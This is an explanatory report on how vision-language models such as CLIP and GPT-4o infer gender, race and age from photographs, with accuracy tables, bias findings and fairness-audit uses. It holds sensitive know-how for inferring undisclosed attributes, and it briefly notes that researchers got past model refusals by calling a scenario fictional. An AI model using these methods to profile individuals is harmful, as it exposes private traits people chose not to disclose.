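# Inferring sensitive attributes from images with vision-language models: accuracy, errors and fairness risks

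## Missing group labels and the models used to fill them in

A vision-language model is an AI model trained on images and text together that can match a picture to a description or answer questions about it. Many of these models will guess a person's gender, age or race from a photograph. Some organisations have pictures of people but no record of which groups they belong to, so they now use these guesses to check whether their other systems treat groups equally. The same ability lets anyone with a photograph try to learn private facts about the person in it.

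Researchers use the term "sensitive attributes" for characteristics that discrimination or privacy law protects, such as race, gender, age, religion and sexual orientation. The list depends on the statute. For US lending, according to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019), the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act both cover race, colour, religion, national origin and sex, but only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers age and marital status, and only the Fair Housing Act covers disability.

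### Why the labels are missing

US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race and, outside mortgages, generally forbids them to ask applicants their race. Lenders may invite applicants to volunteer the information, on the understanding that it will not affect the decision. A car-loan company therefore has to show that it does not discriminate by race, even though it mostly cannot record applicants' race. Health plans have a milder version of the problem. Chen and colleagues note that plans can ask new members about race and ethnicity but cannot get the same information for existing members.

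Elsewhere, the law only partly explains why group labels are missing. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, describe companies that avoid collecting such data because they follow privacy standards that require holding as little as possible, or because they fear bad publicity. Sometimes people decline to share the data when a company asks. According to Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta, and some job applicants hide their gender when the other gender dominates the field.

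Image collections often include group labels, but these may come from annotators who looked at each face and chose a category, rather than from the people pictured. Annotators record the perceived attribute, which is the group an observer would assign from appearance. This can differ from the self-identified attribute, the group a person says they belong to, without anyone having made a mistake. A model that agrees perfectly with annotators may therefore still disagree with the people in the photographs.

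Neither self-reported nor perceived labels suit every purpose. Fabris and colleagues prefer self-reported labels, partly because assigning people to groups from outside can itself do harm. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, call self-identified race the "gold standard" for measurement error, but they point out that someone who discriminates on sight acts on perceived race. Studies can also measure a different attribute. Wang and colleagues give the example of *Gender Shades*, a well-known study of facial analysis software, which treated racial categories as too unstable and labelled skin type instead.

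### What nobody can compute without them

In an example adapted from Chen and colleagues, a lender receives 200 applications, half from group A and half from group B. It approves every applicant from a rich neighbourhood, where most of group A lives, and refuses every applicant from a poor one.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
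| B | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Both | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A disparity is the difference between two groups in the rate of an outcome. Here it is 70% minus 30%, or 40 percentage points. A lender without group labels has only the bottom row, which would look the same if the lender had approved all of group A and none of group B, or the reverse. The disparity could therefore be anything from plus 100 points to minus 100. A million more unlabelled applications would make the estimate of the overall rate very precise but would not narrow that range.

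A disparity can be measured in approval rates, in the share of qualified applicants a model accepts, or in the share of faces a recognition system gets right. A disparity doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways that are relevant to the decision. According to Greenwald and colleagues, US examiners first compare approval rates, then look more closely where the gap is wide.

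### Guessing race from a name and an address

Before analysts used photographs to fill in missing group labels, they used a proxy, an observable substitute for the unrecorded attribute. The standard proxy in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues proposed in 2009 and tested on health-plan members. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for consumer lending, adopted it for loans other than mortgages. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the full method.

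The method starts from the surname. A census list of 151,671 surnames, covering about 90% of the population, gives the share of people with each name who belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. The analyst then looks up where the applicant lives, usually down to a few city blocks, and asks what fraction of each group's national population lives there. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) ÷ the sum of that product over all six groups

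The CFPB gives the example of a person named Smith in California, using the whole state as the location to keep the arithmetic simple. Nationally, 22.22% of Smiths are Black. California is home to 6.03% of Black Americans but 27.76% of Hispanic Americans. Combining surname with location lowers the probability that this Smith is Black to 16.61% and raises the probability that he or she is Hispanic from 1.56% to 5.37%. The calculation assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live. If Black people named Jones were more likely than other Black people to live in a particular neighbourhood, the estimate would be inaccurate.

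The CFPB tested this method on 190,435 mortgage applications, for which lenders record race. The probabilities correlated strongly with the recorded groups for Asian and Pacific Islander (0.83) and Hispanic (0.81) applicants, less strongly for Black applicants (0.70), and hardly at all for American Indian (0.06) or multiracial (0.05) applicants. The agency had already dropped about 12% of its original sample, nearly always because the applicant's surname was not on the list.

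Analysts use a confusion matrix to see which mistakes a method makes, because a correlation doesn't show them. The matrix is a table of how often members of each true group receive each label. The matrix below uses the CFPB's counts and applies the label "Hispanic" to everyone whose probability of being Hispanic is 80% or more.

| Recorded group | Labelled Hispanic | Labelled not Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
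| Hispanic | 7,230 | 3,843 |
| Not Hispanic | 1,084 | 178,278 |

Overall, 97% of these labels are right, but the top row shows that the rule misses more than a third of the Hispanic applicants. Overall accuracy is still high because Hispanic people make up under 6% of the sample. The same cut-off does worse for Black applicants, identifying 4,630 of 11,871 (39%).

### The Ally case

In December 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice ordered the car lender Ally to pay $98 million, of which $80 million was damages for borrowers and $18 million was a penalty. Ally set a base interest rate for each loan and let car dealers add a markup. The agencies concluded that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher markups than similar white borrowers. The Department of Justice estimated the average cost at $200 to $300 over the life of a loan. Nobody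 had recorded the borrowers' race, and Chen and colleagues name BISG as the method used to estimate it. Ally settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Critics attacked the proxy first. In a study for a lenders' trade association, the consultancy Charles River Associates tested BISG on mortgage data and found that it inflated interest-rate disparities for African Americans by 87%, according to the trade magazine *F&I and Showroom*. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), a partisan report by the House Financial Services Committee's Republican staff that the committee did not officially adopt, cited internal CFPB memos. In one, agency staff relayed a lender's finding that BISG had identified only about 19 of every 100 Black applicants in the lender's mortgage files.

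The "19 in 100" figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the CFPB used the probabilities directly in its statistics instead of sorting borrowers with a cut-off. A Black borrower with a 53% score still added 0.53 to the total of Black borrowers. The 87% figure bears more directly on the money, though the industry paid for the study. In the agency's own mortgage test, BISG also estimated 20% more Black applicants than the records contained.

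The House staff's second complaint was about which factors the CFPB should have controlled for. According to a CFPB memo about three other lenders, the disparities for Black and Hispanic borrowers fell by about half once analysts controlled for credit tier, loan term and whether the car was new. Even perfect race labels would not have settled whether the agency should have used those controls.

A proxy can understate a disparity as well as exaggerate it. Greenwald and colleagues later studied a different market, small-business loans, and estimated race from the owners' LinkedIn photographs as well as from BISG. In one set of loans where borrowers had stated their race, the photograph-based measure of being Black correlated with the borrowers' answers at 0.87, against 0.52 for BISG. In a second set, covering about 12,000 applicants, the approval gap between Black and other applicants was 1.3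 percentage points by BISG and 2.3 points by photograph. The second set had no self-identified race to check against, so the larger figure is a gap in perceived race.

BISG remained in use after the dispute. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) still describes such estimates as a routine requirement of fair-lending compliance. The CFPB has since abandoned the legal theory it used them for, under which a neutral policy can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms one group. Its new rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a note by the law firm Venable.

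### What vision-language models changed

To infer race from photographs, Greenwald and colleagues trained a classifier on a separate collection of pictures of business founders whose race was known. They first converted each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image so that similar images have similar numbers, and trained the classifier on these embeddings. It reached 91% accuracy, and people then reviewed the output by hand.

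A vision-language model makes the collection and the training unnecessary because its developers have already trained it on a huge number of images with accompanying text. Models such as OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learn to give similar embeddings to an image and a sentence that fits it. The user writes one sentence for each group, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and the model picks the closest match to the image. Newer models answer typed questions in words. Engineers call this zero-shot use because the model does the task without further training on it. The group the model picks is a machine label, the model itself is the labeller, and the system whose fairness is in question is the audited model.

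A machine label is another proxy, and because it is based on appearance, it is closer to the perceived attribute than to the self-identified one. Switching from gender to age or religion only requires rewriting the text prompt, and the model will return a best match whether or not a photograph can show the attribute.

### Measuring, training and finding out

The harm a wrong label does depends on how the label is used. A fairness auditor needs only group totals and can delete the individual labels after counting. In an audit, mistakes about particular people matter only if they shift the measured rates, in which case a biased system may pass or a fair one may fail. Fabris and colleagues found methods that estimate disparities accurately but predict individuals' groups poorly, which suits auditors who would rather not hold information about each person's group.

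Developers can also use the labels to train a fairer model, but then labelling errors affect the model's decisions. For example, some correction methods give each group its own score cut-off, so a mislabelled applicant is judged against the wrong one. The evidence on whether this is worth the risk is mixed. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) tested six correction methods with guessed labels of varying quality, and reported that correcting with reasonably accurate labels gave fairer results than no correction, at similar accuracy. But Fabris and colleagues cite earlier work in which naive corrections based on noisy labels made models less fair.

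The third use is to learn something about a particular person. Here a correct label can do more harm than a wrong one, because the person may have chosen not to disclose that information. Measuring a disparity can easily lead to this use. After the agencies had estimated the disparity at Ally, $80 million had to go to individual borrowers whose race no one had recorded, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that the government was using a "race test" to decide whom to pay.

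## How a vision-language model assigns a group label

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with their accompanying texts, using 400 million pairs collected from the internet. Each training step used 32,768 pairs, moving the embeddings of matching images and texts closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart. OpenAI did not train CLIP to sort people into groups, but the model can label a person by matching their image to one of several candidate captions, one for each group.

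### Matching a photograph to a sentence

CLIP compares the photograph with each sentence by the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

s = m·d / (|m||d|)

Here m is the embedding of the image and d is the embedding of the sentence. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives m·d. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, |m| and |d| are the lengths of the arrows. If m were (3, 4) and d were (4, 3), s would be (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. A similarity of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. CLIP calculates s for every sentence, and the label comes from the sentence with the highest value.

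Many users also want a probability. To get one, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a fixed number and applies a softmax, a function that turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The example below uses invented similarities and a multiplier of 100, the highest value that Radford and colleagues allowed.

| Sentence | Similarity | Multiplied by 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
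| A photo of a woman | 0.26 | 26 | 88% |
| A photo of a man | 0.24 | 24 | 12% |

The first probability is e²⁶ ÷ (e²⁶ + e²⁴), or 88%. With a multiplier of 10, the same two similarities would give 55% and 45%, so the label would still be "woman" but with much lower confidence.

Probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 88 of every 100 photographs given an 88% probability of showing a woman do show one. This procedure doesn't ensure calibration, because CLIP learned its multiplier while matching captions, and nobody adjusted it by checking gender labels against the people pictured. The 88% may be about right, but an auditor can only find out by testing the model on people whose gender is on record.

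The softmax also uses only the differences between the scores. A photograph of a teapot might have similarities of 0.15 and 0.13, both very low, and the softmax would still give "woman" a probability of 88%. Adding a sentence changes the probabilities. If "A photo of a child" scored 0.25 for the person in the table, they would become 67% woman, 24% child and 9% man.

The list of options can lead a model to give people degrading labels. In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), researchers offered the model demographic groups alongside words such as "thief", "criminal" and "animal". CLIP gave 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19 a crime-related or non-human label. Adding "child" to the list reduced this to 14.7%, but the rate for people over 70 barely changed, from 10.4% to 9.4%.

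An auditor can add a neutral sentence, such as "a photo of a person", to CLIP's options and treat it as "cannot tell", but the sentence matches some groups more closely than others. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, measured the similarity between a neutral sentence and computer-generated faces that differed in controlled ways. The scores were significantly higher for Asian women than for every other group, and significantly lower for Black men. A neutral option could therefore remove some groups from an audit more often than others.

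### How wording changes the label

Radford and colleagues recommend full sentences because the text with web images is rarely a single word. A single word can also be ambiguous, such as "boxer", which may mean a dog or an athlete. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare label. Averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

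Zhang and Chunara (2024), in *Leveraging vision-language models for fair facial attribute classification*, tried different words for the same groups of people. They used UTKFace, a public dataset of about 23,000 face photographs with recorded age, gender and race, and compared CLIP's groups with the recorded ones using the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of photographs belongs together, across all possible pairs, and corrects for chance agreement. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0.

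The index is usually lower than accuracy. For two groups of equal size with equal error rates, it is roughly (2 × accuracy − 1)². The last column below converts Zhang and Chunara's results into approximate accuracy with this formula, which is reasonable because UTKFace has nearly as many women as men.

| Words in the two sentences | Adjusted Rand index | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| woman / man | 0.77 | 94% |
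| female / male | 0.76 | 94% |
| girl / guy | 0.70 | 92% |
| lady / gentleman | 0.66 | 91% |

The difference between the best and worst wording is about three percentage points, or around 750 extra mistakes in 23,000 photographs. Zhang and Chunara attribute this to age, since UTKFace includes babies and children but "lady" and "gentleman" describe adults. If they are right, the extra mistakes are mostly in photographs of young people, but the index doesn't separate mistakes by age. The index also doesn't depend on the names of the groups, so a labeller that called every man a woman and every woman a man would score a perfect 1.

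### Asking a chat model

A model that answers typed questions returns only text, not a similarity for each group, and a program then has to turn that text into a label. AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, made this easier by putting the permitted answers in the question. They gave LLaVA-NeXT six racial categories and told it to reply with a single word or phrase. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash for race, gender and age group together, in a structured format that software can read.

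The wording of the question also affects accuracy on this route. In the same study, GPT-4o mini identified emotions correctly 46.5% of the time when the question used the word "emotion" and 48.7% when it used "facial expression".

A chat model can also abstain, by replying that it cannot tell or by refusing to answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 both refused AlDahoul and colleagues' first questions about race. Auditors need to decide in advance how to handle abstentions, because dropping those photographs changes who is in the sample.

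A forced-choice question is meant to keep the model from abstaining by allowing only the listed groups as answers. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested how models respond when the image doesn't contain the answer. They generated more than 800 images of workers in 15 occupations, with faces hidden or missing, and a human checker removed any image with visible signs of gender. When they asked four models to describe what the person was doing, three almost never mentioned a gender. They then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?"

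The models labelled between 88% and 97% of the hairdressers male, although women hold 92% of hairdressing jobs in the United States. They labelled every firefighter male. Make-up artists were the only occupation that all four models mostly labelled female. The invented workers have no gender, so these labels can't be right or wrong, but they show which gender a model picks when it has to choose. Real photographs of construction workers and nurses whose gender was unclear gave similar results.

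The alternative is to let the model answer that the gender is unclear. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, gave their models four options: only male people visible, only female people visible, both, or gender unclear. They told the models to choose a gender only if they were sure and could see cues for it, and shuffled the options each time because some models favour a particular letter regardless of which option it labels. Each model still had to set its own threshold for "unclear", and the researchers found that the models disagreed about "male" and "female" largely because they had no common standard for when a cue was clear enough.

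The two routes can give very different labels for the same images. *EquiSteer* (2026) compared CLIP with GPT-4o, which was given an "uncertain" option, on 600 AI-generated images. For race, which had five categories, GPT-4o agreed with one human annotator about 95% of the time and with the other 83% to 86% of the time. CLIP agreed with the human labels only about 50% to 55% of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other on about 79% of the images, so no model could match both of them on every image. Gender was much easier to label, and GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on at least 97.8% of images.

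### Asking the same question twice

CLIP performs the same calculation every time it is given the same photograph and sentences. A chat model may not give the same answer twice, because it normally picks each word partly at random. Users can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, but *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that repeat tests remain necessary. Tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change an answer, and a company may update its model without telling users.

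How much a model's answers vary between runs depends on the task. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had three language models sort 5,072 German survey answers into categories twice. One model gave identical results both times, and the other two had reliability scores of 0.99 and about 0.95 out of 1. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) found far more variation when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 43 home videos for signs of autism. Depending on the set-up, the yes-or-no verdict changed between runs for 16% to 37% of the videos, mostly borderline ones.

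Neither experiment involved race or gender. If group labels behave similarly, a clear portrait of an adult will probably get the same gender label every time, but the gender label for a blurred figure may change, as may the racial label for a face near the border between two categories. An auditor can check by having the model label a sample of images several times and counting the changes. Rewording the question is also worthwhile, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

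### Keeping the cases on which models agree

Another way to deal with unreliable answers is to run several models on the same images and keep only the labels they share. This takes a lot of computation for a very large collection, so researchers may use the images on which the models agree to train a small classifier that needs less computation, then use it to label the rest.

Girrbach and colleagues did this to label people in a web-scale image collection. They asked three models for the gender of the person in each of 3 million cropped pictures, and all three gave the same answer for about 73% of them. The researchers took 100,000 examples from these, divided equally among the four answers, and trained a classifier on most of them. They accepted some pictures showing both men and women without full agreement, because the three models agreed on too few of them. The classifier was right on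 97.2% of the examples set aside for testing.

That test was easier than the classifier's actual task, because it included almost none of the pictures the models had disagreed on, and the classifier would later have to label pictures like them. On two other collections, labelled by people, the classifier reached 95% and 90%. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to errors in that collection's labels, and they found human labels there that looked wrong.

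Selection by agreement affects race more. The researchers gathered a million crops for each racial or ethnic group by searching captions for country names and related words. They kept a crop only if all three models assigned it to the group that the caption suggested. This left 33.5% of the crops for the Black category and 2.7% for the Latino category. Some of that gap comes from the captions, since a photograph captioned "Peru" may well show a tourist. The researchers then took 25,000 crops from each group, which was nearly all of the 26,809 left in the Latino category. The classifier therefore learned the Latino category only from the small share of crops that all three models had labeled Latino.

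Agreement between models is good at removing mistakes that only one model makes, but it leaves in those that all of them make. Girrbach and colleagues chose models with different language components and training data to reduce the risk of shared mistakes. Models can still share a mistake if they have all learned to rely on the same cue.

### Hair, clothing and setting

CLIP learned "woman" from all the pictures paired with that word, including the hair, clothes and rooms in them. Its training did not separate a person's gender from the things that usually accompany it. In an example from Zhang and Chunara, a model may label men with long hair or heavy make-up as female because their pictures have embeddings close to those of pictures of women.

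Older gender classifiers, trained for that one task, had the same weakness. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) examined the 33 darker-skinned women whom Watson, a commercial system, had labelled as men. Of these, 29 had short hair. Watson correctly labelled 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. This was only a correlation, because the researchers could not change a woman's hairstyle while keeping the rest of the photograph the same. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) summarises a later experiment that did edit the faces and found that hair length, facial hair and age affected the errors, but skin colour did not. Hair is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 2018 study still found unequal accuracy in a classifier that saw faces without any hair.

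A model can also predict gender from parts of the picture that don't show the person. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) reports that classifiers still predicted the gender label better than chance after researchers had covered the person and left only the background. Girrbach and colleagues noticed something similar with clothing. Their classifier sometimes chose a gender for mostly hidden people whom human annotators had labeled "unclear".

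Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested the effect of clothing by changing only its colour in an image. They measured how close the model's internal representation of the image was to words such as "mother" and "father". Pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue scrubs, and a pink hat cut the male signal for construction workers by about half. This internal signal did not always determine the model's answer. For florists and hairdressers, it leaned female in the middle of the network but faded before the output, and the models mostly answered "male". A labeller that uses a model's internal embeddings could therefore give a different label from the model's written answer.

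Even lighting and expression can shift the scores. Hausladen and colleagues changed one feature at a time in their generated faces and measured how well each face matched descriptions such as "a photo of a friendly person". Smiling changed CLIP's scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. The results show that two photographs of the same person can get different scores, but not how often a smile would change a race or gender label, because the descriptions were of character.

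Mistakes from such cues are systematic. A labeller that relies on hair will repeatedly mislabel short-haired women, and a larger sample of photographs will contain more of these mistakes. In an audit of a construction company, a labeller that relies on work clothes could label many of the women on site as men while labelling the women in the office correctly.

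## How accurate the labels are, and for which groups

In most tests on photographs of faces, vision-language models identify gender correctly 94% to 97% of the time. They are much less accurate on race. On FairFace, a widely used test, models without extra training identify it correctly 53% to 76% of the time, depending on the model and the number of categories. Accuracy on age depends heavily on how wide the age bands are.

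### What counts as a correct label

Most of these figures come from two public collections, FairFace and UTKFace. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built FairFace from 108,501 faces, gathered mainly from Flickr, and aimed for similar numbers in seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Three crowd workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, the researchers took their answer as correct. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and the researchers discarded the image if those three also all differed. The researchers then trained a classifier on the labels and rechecked by hand the images where its output differed from the workers' labels.

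Accuracy on FairFace measures agreement with the attributes that workers perceived in the faces, not with how the people pictured identify themselves. The dataset also leaves out the faces the workers disagreed about most, which probably makes it an easier test than an ordinary set of pictures.

Kärkkäinen and Joo note that Latino is often treated as an ethnicity, but in FairFace they define it as a race that people can judge from a face. They point out that an Asian immigrant in Latin America can be Latino by ethnicity. A labeller that calls this person Asian may be correct under FairFace's definition but contradict how the person identifies.

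UTKFace has about 24,000 faces, 42% of them white, and groups Latino and Middle Eastern people together as "others". Some of its pictures come from web searches for phrases such as "Asian boy". Kärkkäinen and Joo warn that such searches may return only stereotypical faces. Models usually score higher on UTKFace than on FairFace.

### Results from 2021 to 2026

When OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, it tested the model on FairFace without further training. CLIP labeled gender correctly for 95.9% of white faces and 97.2% of non-white faces. Its accuracy across FairFace's nine age bands was 57.1% for white faces and 54.3% for non-white faces. Its race accuracy was 58.3% for white faces and 91.3% for non-white faces. The FairFace classifier in the same comparison only distinguished white from non-white. If CLIP was limited to the same two labels, it mislabeled about four in ten white people as non-white.

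In 2024, AlDahoul and colleagues compared newer models on the 10,954 FairFace test images. They merged East Asian and Southeast Asian, leaving six race categories, and reduced the nine age bands to five.

| Model | Gender | Race (6 groups) | Age (5 bands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.9% | 76.4% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.9% | 75.4% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94.9% | 68.9% | 70.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 95.3% | 64.9% | 54.3% |
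| PaliGemma | 93.6% | 68.1% | 49.8% |
| PaliGemma, trained further on FairFace | 95.8% | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| FairFace's own classifier | 94.4% | 77.7% | 79.0% |

The extra training raised PaliGemma's accuracy by 13 percentage points on race and 30 on age, but only 2 on gender. Part of the gain on race probably comes from learning how FairFace's annotators separate racial groups. That part would not carry over to images that other people labelled.

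The age figures overstate how well the models judge age. People aged 20 to 39 make up 51% of the test images, so putting everyone in that band would have beaten PaliGemma and nearly matched LLaVA-NeXT. The bands are also wide, so GPT-4o's 77.4% accuracy reflects how well it can tell a 35-year-old from a 45-year-old, but not from a 39-year-old.

The most recent of these tests covers models released up to 2025, and newer systems may do better. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) measured gender on UTKFace and race on FairFace, this time with all seven categories.

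| Model | Gender (UTKFace) | Race, 7 groups (FairFace) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 97.1% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 96.8% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.3% | 59.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.0% | 56.5% |
| CLIP | 96.7% | 57.4% |
| BLIP-2 | 94.2% | 52.6% |

CLIP is years older than the top four models but almost equals them on gender. On race, none of the six reached the 68% that GPT-4o scored on the same seven categories in 2024. Training helps. Models that Tan and colleagues trained on FairFace for this task mostly reached 65% to 68%, and AlDahoul and colleagues' retrained PaliGemma reached 75.7%, though about a quarter of its labels were still wrong.

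Published figures for the same model can also differ. AlDahoul and colleagues report 64.2% accuracy for CLIP on the seven race categories, seven percentage points higher than Tan and colleagues' result. CLIP comes in several versions, and the prompt wording may also have differed, so a published score gives auditors only a rough guide to accuracy in another set-up.

### How the question changes the score

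*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 models on multiple-choice questions about faces, including 1,500 on age, gender and race. Some questions showed several photographs and asked, for example, how many of the people were in their thirties. The best model answered 69.5% of the 1,500 correctly, and people answered 72.3%. Random guessing would get about 25%.

GPT-4o scored only 46.9%, mostly because it often refused to answer and the researchers counted refusals as errors. AlDahoul and colleagues had avoided refusals by telling the model that the scenario was fictional. Auditors need to distinguish wrong labels from refusals, because either can produce a low score.

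Accuracy also depends on which wrong answers a multiple-choice question offers. When Narayan and colleagues asked one model about age in FairFace pictures, it was right 88% of the time if the wrong answers were picked at random, but only 53% of the time if they were neighbouring age bands. The model could usually tell a young adult from a pensioner but often confused people in their twenties with people in their thirties.

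Narayan and colleagues asked three models to reason step by step, which lowered their accuracy on the age, gender and race questions by between 3 and 20 percentage points.

### Whose gender the models get wrong

The clearest drop in accuracy is for children. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, trained a small version of CLIP further on 11,000 FairFace images and measured how well it predicted gender by age. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen woman or girl gets a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man or boy. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

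| Age | AUC for gender |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 88.5% |
| 3–9 | 91.5% |
| 10–19 | 94.2% |
| 20–29 | 99.1% |
| 30–39 | 99.5% |
| 40–49 | 99.5% |
| 50–59 | 99.2% |
| 60–69 | 98.1% |
| 70 and over | 97.1% |

The model ranked about one pair in nine in the wrong order for babies and toddlers, compared with one in 200 for people in their thirties and forties. Bakker and colleagues also tried a training method meant to narrow such gaps, but it barely changed the figures for the youngest groups.

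Some of the model's apparent gender errors on babies may be errors in FairFace's labels, which are crowd workers' guesses, perhaps based on clothes or a hairband.

Differences by race are smaller and less consistent. Kärkkäinen and Joo cite earlier studies in which commercial gender classifiers did better on men and on lighter-skinned faces. CLIP did not repeat that pattern in OpenAI's 2021 test, where it was over 95% accurate for all 14 combinations of race and sex:

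| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 96.3% | 97.1% |
| White | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| Indian | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| Latino | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 98.3% | 97.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| East Asian | 96.8% | 96.4% |

White women had the lowest accuracy and Black women were slightly above average. Bakker and colleagues' retrained version of CLIP, however, did worse on Black faces, with an AUC of 95.0% against 97.7% to 99.3% for the other six groups. The two results use different measures and versions of CLIP, so they don't contradict each other, but they mean an auditor can't assume which racial group a given labeller will perform worst on.

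Similar accuracy on gender across racial groups also doesn't guarantee similar treatment. When OpenAI added degrading words to CLIP's list of possible labels, the model gave a non-human label to 14.4% of Black faces, 5.5% of white faces and no East Asian faces.

Accuracy can also differ by sex. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in Large Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Demographic Attributes and Prompts*, tested seven open models on 24,106 UTKFace pictures. Five correctly labelled a smaller share of males than females. The widest gap was in a version of ShareGPT4V, which correctly labelled 99.1% of females but 92.5% of males. LLaVA-1.6 34B had almost no gap, at 97.3% for males and 97.2% for females.

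All these tests recognise only two genders. Errors for transgender and non-binary people need separate treatment.

### Whose race the models get wrong

The same study shows much larger differences for race. The table gives the share of each group's faces that a model labelled correctly.

| Model | White | Black | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 92% | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 94% | 90% | 93% | 84% |
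| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 94% | 86% | 96% | 70% |
| ShareGPT4V, larger version | 84% | 76% | 94% | 82% |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 81% | 90% | 96% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-V 11B | 71% | 88% | 92% | 44% |
| MiniCPM-V 8B | 50% | 76% | 98% | 67% |

All seven models recognised nearly all the Asian faces, but two missed more than half of the Indian faces, and MiniCPM-V missed half of the White faces.

LLaVA-1.6 34B scores at least 92% in every column of the table, but Tan and colleagues found it to be 66.9% accurate on FairFace. The table leaves out UTKFace's 1,713 "others", who include the Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and it has one Asian category where FairFace has two. The higher figure would badly mislead an organisation whose customers include many Latino people.

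Splitting the Asian category lowers accuracy for other models too. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.4% with six race categories to 68% with seven, a difference of about 920 pictures. If its other labels stayed the same, GPT-4o confused East and Southeast Asian for roughly 31% of the 2,965 Asian faces in the test.

Race labels can also be less accurate for one sex. Tan and colleagues found accuracy gaps between men and women of 6.4 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 5.7 for Gemma 3, against 1.8 for LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. They don't name the lower-scoring sex in their main results, but it can be worked out from the overall accuracy. For all four models, the figures are consistent only if the higher-scoring group makes up about 47% of the images, which is the share of women in FairFace. The higher scores therefore belong to women, and Llama 4 Scout labeled race correctly for roughly 60%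 of the women and 54% of the men.

### When people disagree about race

A wrong race label is often one that another person would have chosen. Girrbach and colleagues checked the classifiers that they had used on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with captions, by asking two people to label 648 pictures. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

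κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For race and ethnicity, the average kappa was 0.638 between a person and the classifier, and 0.654 between the two people.

The eight possible answers were seven groups and "unclear". If all eight were equally common, chance agreement would be 12.5%, and the two people would have agreed on about 70% of the pictures. The classifier would have agreed with each of them almost as often, on about 68%.

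Disagreement between human annotators limits how closely any labeller can match them. If two annotators agree on 70% of pictures, a labeller can match both on those pictures but at most one on the rest, so its average agreement with them can't exceed 85%. It could score higher against one annotator by copying that person's habits, but it would then disagree more often with the other.

Girrbach and colleagues note that other studies found even less agreement between people. They chose their 648 pictures so that each of the classifier's labels appeared about equally often, which probably favoured clearer cases.

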